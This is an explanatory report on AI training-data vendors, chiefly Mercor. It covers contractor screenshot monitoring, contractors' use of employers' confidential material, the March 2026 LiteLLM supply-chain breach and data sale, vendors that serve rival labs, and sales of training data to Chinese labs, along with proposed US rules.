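Screenshots of contractors at work contain the tasks, the rubrics and the guide, so a vendor that collects them creates a second copy of the material it wants to protect. On a project with 500 people who each work 20 hours a week, taking one screenshot a minute produces 600,000 a week. The vendor would hold about that many at any time if it deleted each one after seven days, and more than 31 million after a year if it kept them all.

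A thief might be able to reconstruct the guide from the screenshots of one person's first day on the project. Restricting access to the original document would then do little to keep it secret if the screenshots were easier to reach. The plaintiffs in *Ananthula* allege that the March theft exposed screenshots from Insightful along with interviews and identity documents.

The screenshots can also contain secrets that belong to neither the vendor nor its client. If a lawyer checks office email during a Mercor session, Insightful might capture a privileged message. The lawyer may then have broken a duty to their own client without sending anything to anyone. White and Beltran say Mercor contradicts itself by having contractors promise not to disclose their employers' confidential information while requiring them to run software that can copy it from their screens.

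Someone who works for several vendors might have a Handshake task for one lab open during a Mercor session for another. If Mercor shared screenshots with clients, as the plaintiffs allege, the second lab could also receive an image of its rival's task without asking for it.

A vendor could avoid much of this by recording only the window that contains the project, but it would miss a chatbot open in another window, which is one of the main things it wants to catch. Contractors can protect their employers by using a separate computer for the work, but that costs them money, and the employment suit against Mercor already includes a complaint about unreimbursed expenses.

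### Employers' secrets in training tasks

Contractors can also pass confidential material to a lab by putting it into a task. Thitipun Srinarmwong, another plaintiff in *Ananthula*, alleges that Mercor's project managers and reviewers encouraged contractors to use real data from their firms, provided they removed the source or changed it slightly. He says reviewers criticised his work as too short and vague when he wrote it to protect confidential information. Bevvino-Berv says he saw financial models and prompts on Mercor projects that he suspected came from other companies.

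Neither claim proves that a firm's secrets entered a training set. Bevvino-Berv reports a suspicion, and the conduct Srinarmwong describes could have been limited to a few reviewers. Mercor's denial also covers these claims. But the pressure Srinarmwong describes can arise without anyone intending to collect secrets. Reviewers want realistic tasks, and a contractor short of time can make a task realistic by adapting something from work. The alternative is to invent a whole company, as Mercor's teams did for APEX-Agents.

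Removing names protects people's privacy better than it protects a company's secrets. If a spreadsheet contains an unusual method that a bank developed for valuing insurers, deleting the bank's name or slightly changing the figures would not hide the method.

Besides the lab, reviewers read the spreadsheet, and so may other contractors who write tasks from the same files. On a finance project, many of these people come from competing banks, so the material could reach a firm's direct rivals before any model trains on it. If the firm found out and sued, screenshots of the contractor copying from the original could help prove where the task came from.

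Some companies have also tried to buy existing material. The Journal reported that Mercor had approached people on LinkedIn for materials from their past work, and that those people said they did not own the rights. In online postings, Mercor offered $100 each for contractors' personal-finance documents, such as spreadsheets and presentations, and $100 for a person's Google Maps history. People can usually sell their own household budget, but they generally can't sell a presentation they made for an employer, because the employer normally owns it.

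Mercor's competitor Handshake has looked for similar material. Its co-founder, Garrett Lord, wrote on LinkedIn that the company wanted to buy codebases, internal databases and more, and that it anonymises everything. "The stuff that's not on the internet is what we need," he wrote. A company may sell its own database if its contracts and privacy law allow it, but an individual contractor is much less likely to have the right to sell the same database.

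The Jerusalem Post reports that Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who researches AI, told the Journal that companies are turning to people with experience of complex work in finance, healthcare, law and science. People in these fields routinely handle other people's confidential information. Longpre sees an incentive to capture the market first and work out the rules afterwards. A lab that wants to avoid buying stolen material could ask for a record of where each file came from, but the vendor would often have to rely on the contractor's word.

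## The theft of data from Mercor in March 2026

A vendor's servers may hold its contractors' finished tasks, identity documents and recorded interviews. In late March 2026 thieves broke into Mercor's systems, and a group using the name Lapsus$ offered about four terabytes of data for sale. There is no sign that a contractor helped the thieves. The break-in has been traced to a free software package that thousands of companies use.

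### How the attackers reached Mercor

The package, LiteLLM, is a library of code that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. Its developers checked their releases with a security scanner called Trivy, which a hacking group known as TeamPCP had tampered with. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish two tainted versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages. By their account, hidden code in both versions searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

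The tainted versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. Some press accounts, such as SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, wrongly give the date as 27 March. Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list about both versions on the 24th, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and its technology chief, Jaff, also gives the date as 24 March.

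Forty minutes was long enough for the tainted code to reach many computers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, which averages about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those would have been automated repeats or requests for older versions. Companies were safe if they had set their software to use one fixed version of LiteLLM, rather than letting it fetch the newest. A company could also install the tainted code without having chosen LiteLLM, if another package it used depended on LiteLLM.

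On 31 March Mercor became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the campaign had hit it, according to Hartman's (2026) *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, an update for the security training organisation SANS. Hartman adds that the thieves reportedly entered Mercor's network with a stolen credential for its VPN, which staff use to connect remotely. If so, Mercor's systems may have treated them as staff.

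Lapsus$ announced the theft on 30 March, so if the thieves got in through LiteLLM, they took less than a week. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at the security company Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected, which suggests that the attackers collected credentials first and then looked for valuable victims. They may not have known that they would find AI labs' training material.

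### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor confirmed the incident and its link to LiteLLM, and said it had moved promptly to contain the damage and hired outside investigators. It did not answer questions about Lapsus$ for Nolan's (2026) article, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor later acknowledged that the breach had exposed client information, but said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms.

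The four-terabyte figure comes from the sellers. The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found this amount, but then attributes the details to court filings and the hackers. Reports also differ on what the sellers claimed. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Lapsus$ claimed only hundreds of gigabytes.

Lisa Gill, a resident of Hawaii, filed one of the first lawsuits, a class action in California, on 1 April. She alleges that Mercor relied on LiteLLM without monitoring it properly and left more than 40,000 people exposed to identity theft. Some later suits also challenge Mercor's monitoring of contractors.

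| | Mercor's statements | The sellers' claims | Allegations in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No figure in its first statement | About four terabytes | Data about more than 40,000 people |
| Personal data | No employee data affected; no evidence of fraudulent use | A user database, video interviews and passports | Names and Social Security numbers |
| Company data | Client information, with limited effect on customers' data | Source code and database records | Mercor's internal practices for collecting contractors' information |

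According to Hartman, the sellers listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of interviews and identity documents, which add up to 4.15 terabytes. The list has no separate entry for clients' training tasks, though some could have been in the database or the code.

The four-terabyte total is a poor measure of how much post-training know-how leaked, because that much data could include every guide Mercor had ever written or none of them. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video. A ten-page project guide takes up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so a thousand guides would need no more space than two minutes of video.

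### Meta leaves, OpenAI stays

Within days of the announcement, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. The Next Web, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. A Meta spokesman later confirmed to Bindley both the pause and an inquiry.

Meta has not resumed work with Mercor. According to teiss, Meta told reporters that it had ended the work after a security review. In July, Dina listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, under a headline that said Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach. By early December, there were no reports that Meta and Mercor had reconciled.

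Meta and OpenAI may have reacted differently because they learned of different losses, since Mercor gave each customer findings about its own data. But Meta could also move work to Scale AI, in which it has a large stake, more easily than OpenAI could, so the different reactions don't show that Meta lost more. A lab in the middle of several projects might stay with a vendor even after a serious leak, because stopping would delay the next model and would not recover the leaked data.

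Mercor grew quickly without Meta. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the company's annualised revenue at about $1 billion shortly before the theft. By June, annualised revenue had passed $2 billion. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Riley notes that the round included an offer to buy employees' shares and that Mercor has not disclosed how much of the money was new capital.

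This growth is good evidence that labs still needed new tasks, but weak evidence that the leak did little harm, because Mercor's sales don't measure what its customers lost. If a rival trains on a stolen set of tasks, the lab that ordered them loses its lead, while the vendor can sell that lab another set. Mercor itself lost a large customer and has lawsuits to defend, so it had reasons to improve its security.

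### Whether the data was worth billions

The most dramatic estimate is attributed to Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. TBPN Digest's *Mercor data breach exposes candidate profiles tied to PII and video* (2026) quotes him as saying that an "incredible amount" of leading training data was "now available to China". The digest also values the data at billions of dollars, but it is unclear whether that figure is Tan's. It is a weak source because it is an unsigned summary that misspells Tan's name in two different ways. Tan may well have made the remark, but the digest offers no evidence about what was in the files or who bought them.

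Mercor's revenue gives a rough check on the figure. The company took in roughly $360 million in 2025 and much less before that, so even with the first months of 2026, its customers had probably paid it less than $1 billion in total by the time of the theft. Replacing the stolen tasks could not have cost billions. Reaching that figure requires assuming that the tasks were worth several times what labs paid for them and that the thieves got nearly all of them.

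The stolen files are "available to China" in the sense that a Chinese company could try to buy them, as it could anything offered for sale to criminals. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to do so, and points to Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained their models on Claude's answers on a large scale. If the allegation is true, these companies will go against a competitor's wishes in order to catch up. Paying an extortion gang for stolen files would be a bigger step, and nobody has reported that any of them has done so.

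### A $1 million price and a $1.5 million payroll

Kannegieter compares the reported asking price for the data, $1 million without exclusive rights, with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor was paying its contractors. A buyer would thus get what might be months of work for less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Kannegieter says nobody outside knew how much of the leak was training data or trade secrets and how much was information about the experts.

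The comparison indicates roughly how expensive such work is to produce, but it is a flawed measure of what a thief gained. Mercor's daily payroll later rose above $4 million, which would make the same files look almost three times as good a bargain. The payroll also covers tasks that reviewers rejected, tasks that models have since learned to do, and work that contractors did on clients' own platforms, which the thieves may not have reached.

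An asking price also doesn't measure value. The seller may have named a figure to frighten Mercor into paying, and a non-exclusive sale can bring in $1 million from each of several buyers. The price also covered the personal data. Divided among the 40,000 people in Gill's complaint, it comes to $25 each, so the seller may have based it on the data's use for identity fraud and assigned no value to the tasks.

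A developer thinking of buying would care about how many tasks it could use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the files contain *N* tasks, of which a share *u* is usable. Buying an equivalent new task would cost *p*, checking a stolen one costs *s*, and the seller wants *a*. The buyer's gain is:

*N* × (*u* × *p* − *s*) − *a*

With 10,000 tasks, a price of $1,000 for each new one, $100 to check each stolen one and an asking price of $1 million, the result depends heavily on *u*:

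| Usable share | Saved on new tasks | Paid to the seller and for checking | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $2 million | −$1.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $2 million | 0 |
| 50% | $5 million | $2 million | +$3 million |

In every row, buying the same 10,000 tasks from a vendor would have cost $10 million. Sellers of stolen data do not offer refunds, and the buyer cannot know *u* in advance because the thieves may not know what a good task looks like. Skipping the checks would be worse. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends $2,400 on computing per task. At that rate, training on all 10,000 would cost $24 million, and if only 20% were good, more than $19 million of that would be wasted. A smaller developer might spend less per task, but it would waste the same share.

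The files could be worth more than this. A developer with a weaker model can use tasks that the leading labs have outgrown. The buyer might also value the project guides more than the tasks. The guides hardly figure in Kannegieter's comparison because they cost the vendor very little in contractors' wages.

The lab's loss is a separate amount. For example, a lab might pay $5,000 for exclusive use of a task that normally sells for $1,000, which is in line with the premium that founders described to Epoch AI. The extra $4,000 is for keeping the task from rivals. If the task leaks before the lab has finished training on it, the lab loses most of that $4,000, even if the thief never finds a use for the task. Kannegieter worries that this will discourage investment in new datasets, since others could get them without paying. Mercor's later sales suggest that one theft was not enough to have that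 effect.

Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, an investor in Mercor, is much less worried that others could easily catch up. Seven months after the theft, he said Mercor had built "something hard to replicate" through its years of work with labs. Das has a financial interest in saying so, but the claim fits what Epoch AI's interviewees said about management being the bottleneck. Anyone with the stolen data would still need people who know how to run a project of several hundred experts.

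### The vendor puts the pieces back together

Dividing the work among contractors did not limit this theft, because the vendor has to collect all the tasks to review them, pay for them and deliver them. Someone who wanted half of a project's tasks might have to persuade dozens of writers to share them, but someone who breaks into the vendor's storage can take the whole project, perhaps with the guide, the reviewers' corrections and the names of the best writers. If the vendor has several labs as clients, the same break-in may reach several labs' projects.

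The theft also makes it harder to separate outsiders from insiders. TeamPCP began as an outsider, tampering with software that Mercor did not write. If the report about the VPN is correct, the last stage used a compromised account, which counts as insider risk even though the thief never worked for Mercor. A codename offers little protection against such a thief when the vendor's records identify the client behind it.

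Sharing a vendor does not necessarily make any one lab's data less safe. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious theft in a year. If five labs each use a different vendor, the chance that at least one lab loses data is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, but it is almost impossible for all five to lose data in the same year. If they all use one vendor, the chance that any lab loses data falls to 5%, but a single theft may expose all five. Each lab's risk is 5% either way. However, a vendor that holds five labs' secrets is a more attractive target, so its risk may be higher than 5%, and a thief can compare how the labs work. On the other hand, a large vendor can afford a better security team than a small vendor can.

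Mercor's explanation for the limited damage suggests that the most useful protection in this case is to have contractors log in to the lab's own platform and write their tasks there. The vendor may then hold their names, hours and pay but no copy of the work. However, the lab has to manage thousands of outside accounts, which brings back the problems of rented logins and stolen passwords. The vendor can also end up with a copy by accident if it takes screenshots while people work. Mercor had customers to reassure when it said the effect was limited, and its statement does not cover what happened to customers who did not use their own platforms.

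Limits on downloads would help against a theft of this size. To take four terabytes in six days, the thieves would have had to copy about eight megabytes a second around the clock, and a system that monitors for unusual traffic has a fair chance of detecting that. A few hundred project guides would fit in a single email, so the system would be much less likely to detect their theft.

Kannegieter wants the US government to help protect companies like Mercor with security tests, support after an attack and warnings about specific threats. The National Security Agency already offers cybersecurity services to defence contractors. Warnings would have to arrive quickly to be useful. Wiz found that TeamPCP starts exploring a victim's cloud systems within 24 hours of confirming that a stolen credential works. On 23 March, a member of the mailing list where Coopersmith posted wrote that the Trivy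 attack was still spreading, but Mercor could have acted on that only if it knew that LiteLLM's developers used Trivy. The next day's warning named LiteLLM itself, and anyone who had installed the tainted versions then had perhaps a day to replace every password and key on the affected computers.

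## One vendor, several labs: the sale of training data to Chinese developers

A lab can hire the same vendor as a rival and benefit from the rival's work without stealing anything. The large vendors serve several competing labs at once, and some also sell to developers in China.

### How know-how moves without a leak

Suppose a vendor builds a replica of a workplace chat program for one lab and spends weeks closing loopholes in it. If the lab did not pay for exclusive rights, the vendor may be free to change the names, messages and tasks and sell the replica to a second lab, which then gets software already tested in the first lab's project. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk, vendors may adapt or reuse environments. They have good reason to, because complex replicas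 are expensive.

Quality checks carry over from one client to the next even more easily. Once Mercor's reviewers knew that models were scattergunning, they could hardly ignore it when checking the next client's rubrics. That client would get better rubrics without seeing any of the tasks from which Mercor had learned about the problem.

The vendor's staff also move between projects and between companies. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that employees of the vendor micro1 began receiving messages in February in which Mercor promised to "move fast" and make an "extremely aggressive offer". A project lead who accepts such an offer may bring years of experience with several labs' requirements. Contractors have less of this experience, but many work on several platforms at once.

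Foody presents some of this sharing as a selling point. He writes that big technology companies, developers of open models and large corporations are now adopting the capabilities Mercor built for the leading labs. This goes further than his remark that work for labs and work for ordinary businesses improve each other, because some developers of open models compete with the labs. But "capabilities" could mean general methods and software, and Foody does not suggest that Mercor gives one client's documents to another.

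### How common the overlap is

It is normal for a vendor to supply several labs and for a lab to use several vendors. Wikipedia's article *Surge AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among Surge AI's customers, and Mercor's customer list is similar. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* reports that some labs, such as Anthropic, have tried many start-ups.

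When each lab uses several vendors, two rivals are very likely to share at least one. If there were ten vendors and each lab picked four at random, the chance that two labs had no vendor in common would be 15 in 210, or about 7%. A few large companies hold most of the market, so the real chance is probably lower.

Vendors do not seem to publish how many contractors have worked for two competing labs, but a simple formula gives an idea. If a vendor has *N* suitable experts, and two labs' projects draw *a* and *b* of them at random, the expected number who work on both is:

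*a* × *b* / *N*

If a vendor chose at random from 400 organic chemists to staff two projects of 100 people each, it could expect 25 of them to work on both, compared with 0.5 if it chose from 20,000 generalists. Overlap is therefore greatest in rare specialities, where a rival may also learn the most from a lab's orders. In practice, vendors prefer people who did well on earlier projects, which raises the overlap among the most experienced experts.

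### Why Scale AI's clients left

Before June 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all bought from Scale AI, and each presumably knew that the others did. Then Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that some customers questioned Scale's neutrality and looked for alternatives. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale because rival labs feared strategic and technical information would leak.

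The deal may have weakened Scale's incentive to keep Google's secrets from Meta, although Scale's staff knew no more about Google's projects than before. A vendor that depends equally on Google and Meta would lose a great deal by passing secrets from one to the other, but a vendor half-owned by Meta might gain from it. That possibility was a concern even without evidence that Scale had told Meta anything.

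Google's plan to leave Scale is some of the best evidence that vendors learn things worth hiding, since changing a main supplier is expensive and disruptive. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google may also have disliked paying a company whose profits went partly to Meta. Google's manuals were also found in open documents that month, which gave it another reason to leave. Google may not have left completely, since noyb still listed it and OpenAI as Scale customers in October 2026.

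### Keeping clients apart inside a vendor

Law firms that act for competing clients sometimes set up information barriers that bar the two teams from discussing their work or opening each other's files. A vendor could do the same for rival labs. It could also make project leads wait, perhaps six months, before they take on a competitor's project in the same field. By then, most of what they knew about the first lab's model's weaknesses would be obsolete, though what they learned about grading would still be useful.

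Barriers are hard to maintain in a small company. Surge had about 110 employees in 2025. Dividing them evenly among the five customers on Wikipedia's list, with nobody working for two labs, would leave 22 people for each, including managers, engineers and accountants. The barriers would also have to cover software. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. If any of those models use examples from old projects to check new tasks, one client's methods could reach another without anyone deciding to share them.

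Strict separation would also remove part of the benefit that Foody advertises. Each lab wants its vendor to use what it has learned from other clients without passing on what it learns from that lab, and no vendor can offer this to all its clients.

### What Chinese labs buy from American vendors

On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported an estimate that China's six biggest AI labs together pay American data-labelling companies roughly $500 million a year. According to EconoTimes, the estimate came from two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for reinforcement learning environments.

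*The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk based largely on the Forbes report, reports that American salespeople met Chinese labs at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The labs had brought lists of the data they wanted. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. The vendor AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet lab executives. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs and had hired a manager for the region. Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers.

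These figures account for only part of the $500 million. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026 and was rising, so its second-quarter revenue must have been between $307 million and $614 million. Two per cent of that is $6 million to $12 million, or roughly $25 million to $50 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives $75 million to $100 million. Surge, Turing and smaller companies would have to supply the other $400 million or more. That is possible, since Surge alone had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, but its sales to China are not public.

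A Chinese estimate suggests a smaller market. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's budget for core, high-end training data at one to two billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million). It may leave out simpler labelling work or purchases from abroad, which would explain the difference. Without published invoices, $500 million is best read as "hundreds of millions". Even $500 million is modest by American standards, since it averages about $83 million for each of the six labs, while Hovde writes that each leading lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such data in 2025.

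ChinaTalk's investigation, published on 11 November, linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes stresses that the work and the evidence varied, and that the list does not prove all nine sold environments. The most specific finding comes from data ChinaTalk reviewed, which indicated that Mercor had sold environments for practising software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages about purchases between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, without establishing what Alibaba bought. The two reports support each other, but neither includes a public contract.

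Tencent's interest in cybersecurity raises the question of whether vendors are selling tasks that train models to hack. ChinaTalk did not find that the sales covered cybersecurity or biology, and it cautioned that coding tasks do not necessarily teach a model to attack computers.

### Two per cent, or less than one

In early December, founders of micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of Forbes' reporting. Mercor's head confirmed that the company has such clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

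The critics have their own interests. Micro1, led by Ali Ansari, competes with Mercor and had to fend off Mercor's recruiters in February. Scale is also a competitor, but its objection is at least consistent with its past conduct. Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

The figures of 2% and under 1% can both be true, because China's share of Mercor's revenue could halve as the company grew, without Chinese labs buying any less. According to 茄子, Mercor told investors it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. Chinese sales of $25 million a year would be 0.9% of revenue at that rate. They would be 2% at the second-quarter rate, if revenue that quarter was at the bottom of the possible range.

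Despite the small share, Mercor reportedly hopes to win more clients in Asia, including Chinese model developers, and plans to open an office there in 2027. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported the plan in November, citing two people who knew of it and spoke to The Information.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how much a Chinese lab gains. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $25 million would buy between 12,500 and 125,000 tasks. That could be a large part of a lab's practice material even if the money is a small part of Mercor's business.

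### What the evidence shows vendors have sold

The December accusations run together three kinds of sale that differ in law and in how much they harm the first client.

| What a Chinese lab might buy | Example | Does the vendor need an earlier client's permission? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another client's confidential material | The project guide for an OpenAI project | Yes | Accusations from rivals, but no published document that proves it |
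| Non-exclusive data | A ready-made set of coding tasks | No, if the vendor kept the right to resell it | Fairly strong for Mercor, which advertises such sets and appears to have sold environments to Alibaba |
| Skill from earlier projects | New tasks from a team that once worked for Anthropic | Usually not | Very likely wherever a vendor serves both, but hard to observe |

Mercor's denial concerns copying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Such copying would be a serious breach if it involved the two companies' confidential material. The evidence mainly supports the less dramatic claim that American vendors sell Chinese labs data that the vendors are entitled to sell.

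Reselling ready-made datasets can still pass on some of an earlier client's know-how. Roko's Basilisk says vendors build these datasets for one lab and then resell them. If so, the first lab's requests determined the subjects, the difficulty and perhaps the style of grading. A buyer can study the catalogue to see what American labs wanted some months earlier. According to EconoTimes, Forbes found that ready-made data may also reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing ways to train their models. A lab that chose the non-exclusive price gave up the right to prevent resale, even if it didn't consider Chinese buyers at the time.

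### Whether the sales improve Chinese models

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argues in Lawfare that the United States should stop these sales. His argument depends partly on the data being valuable, and for that he cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis is well informed about the industry, but this is its opinion. Both models also benefited from other changes, and nobody outside the labs can separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the environments.

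A Mercor experiment gives firmer evidence that such data can improve a model. In a guide of 1 September, Mercor reported training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of Alibaba's models, on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At ordinary prices the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, a small sum for a large lab. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has a reason to publish good results, and the gain may be smaller on work that is less like the training tasks. Mercor does not say in the guide that Alibaba bought the tasks. The model is open, so anyone can train it, and Mercor could just as well use the result to advertise to an American bank.

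### Whether China could replace American vendors

Dagher then argues that Chinese labs could not easily get the same data at home. He quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". He also quotes Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" like the American one. Dagher adds that even if China could produce the data, doing so would use up scarce computing power and labour. American vendors rely heavily on AI models to generate tasks and judge attempts, as Mercor's spending on them confirms.

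But the Chinese industry has grown quickly since Lambert's visit. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, report that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, reportedly with Alibaba as the main investor. They estimate that Chinese data companies are six months to a year behind their American counterparts. Records of user behavior sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and complete records of a piece of work sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,480). Those prices are within the American range for a task, although the products are not identical.

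Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which used to rely on data from its own apps, now buys large amounts from outside and in August made AI data a top-level department. This will help Chinese vendors, but ByteDance buys globally, so American vendors could also get more orders.

The market has grown fast, but the data is still unreliable. Z Finance describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end of the chain received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items were made carefully, presumably because the client would inspect them, and the other 95% were padding. Some vendors also withheld data. Labs have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data to measure what it adds, and they blacklist suppliers whose data adds nothing. That should drive out the worst companies within a few rounds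 of orders.

*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's 2028 plan to build national datasets, prompted by Chinese making up only 1.3% of web content. The plan may do little to replace Mercor or Surge, because a shortage of Chinese text is a different problem from a shortage of graded tasks.

On this evidence, Dagher is right that losing American vendors would hurt Chinese labs now, but the harm might last only a year or two. A ban would also send customers to UniPat and its competitors, since those customers could no longer buy from better-established rivals. Kannegieter agrees with Dagher that expert data is central to the American lead, but already calls that advantage "rapidly vanishing".

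### The rule Dagher proposes

American law already restricts some sales of data to China. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which declared that bulk access to Americans' personal data by China and other "countries of concern" threatens national security. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. By April 2025 the Justice Department had written detailed rules, under which someone who sells Americans' genetic or location data in bulk to a Chinese company can face civil penalties or prison.

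The rules do not cover most training tasks, because section 202.249 excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A task made up of an invented company's accounts and a rubric, for example, contains no personal data. Dagher therefore wants the president to issue a new order and the Justice Department to add a rule on "covered AI development services". Under this proposal, vendors could not sell to Chinese developers on a government list. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data is for, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

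Dagher limits the rule to data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification. He exempts open-source environments and publicly available datasets because restricting publication is legally riskier than restricting a service. The First Amendment protects the publication of information, and the Berman Amendment, an exception in IEEPA, prevents the president from directly regulating "informational materials".

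This leaves a gap where the evidence of sales is strongest. A ready-made set of coding tasks isn't built to the Chinese buyer's specification, but it isn't available to the general public either. If the rule covered such sets, a vendor could argue that they are informational materials. Vendors could get around a rule that covered only custom work by selling ready-made sets to Chinese buyers instead. That rule would still have some effect, because custom work is probably worth more to a lab, which can direct it at its own model's failures.

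Enforcement looks easier for training data than for AI models, which have millions of users. Data vendors have a few large customers, and a purchase of thousands of tasks leaves invoices and contracts. But a Chinese lab could buy through a company in a third country, which is why Dagher wants checks on ownership. It could also order from a vendor outside the United States. Hovde points out that Indian companies in particular are well placed to meet demand for specialised datasets.

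Dagher also counts on informants. Under an existing law, people who report IEEPA violations receive 10–30% of the penalty from a $300 million fund, so a $10 million fine could earn an informant $1 million to $3 million. He notes that vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors. But codenames would keep most of them, like Katya, from knowing that their client was a banned lab. The useful informants would be the vendor's project leads, salespeople and accountants, who are far fewer and have more to lose.

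### The cost to American companies

The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restricting exports would damage American open-source AI, because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own expert networks could survive such a rule. He seems to be arguing that vendors need many buyers to keep prices low for smaller developers. This is not very convincing for Mercor, which took in more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and can manage without 1% or 2% of its revenue. It is more plausible for AfterQuery, with its $50 million from China, and for ready-made sets, where each extra sale costs the vendor almost nothing. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers of data-labelling companies have cut their spending from time to time, which makes extra buyers more valuable than their current share of revenue suggests.

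Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, has suggested a narrower restriction. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies that want government contracts should not help firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies build AI. Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a federal contract in July. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese commentary, objects that American politicians will not tolerate even 2% of a company's revenue coming from China. With so low a share, Mercor would find it easy to give up sales to the listed firms to keep its government work. The restriction would give a vendor with large Chinese sales and no government work no reason to change.

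Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China. He compares this to the smuggling of advanced chips, which happens despite export controls that he still considers worthwhile because they raise China's costs. The comparison is imperfect because a single leaked dataset can serve every lab in the country, while a smuggled chip can serve only one buyer at a time.

### Reviewing investors instead of customers

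ARI's proposal of September 2025 concerns foreign ownership of vendors. Hovde argues that a foreign investor could gain access to valuable datasets and, because vendors work so closely with labs' researchers, to the labs' trade secrets. She wants to require foreign investors in American data-annotation companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that can block such deals or impose conditions on them. Requiring this in every case would take a rule change, but Hovde thinks the government could probably require it now, by issuing guidance, for vendors whose data trains models in areas such as national security or critical infrastructure.

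The two proposals would address different risks. A CFIUS review would not have prevented Alibaba from buying environments as an ordinary customer, and Dagher's rule would not prevent a foreign shareholder from learning about OpenAI's projects through a vendor's board. Neither proposal would have applied to the case that alarmed the labs most, because Meta is an American company.

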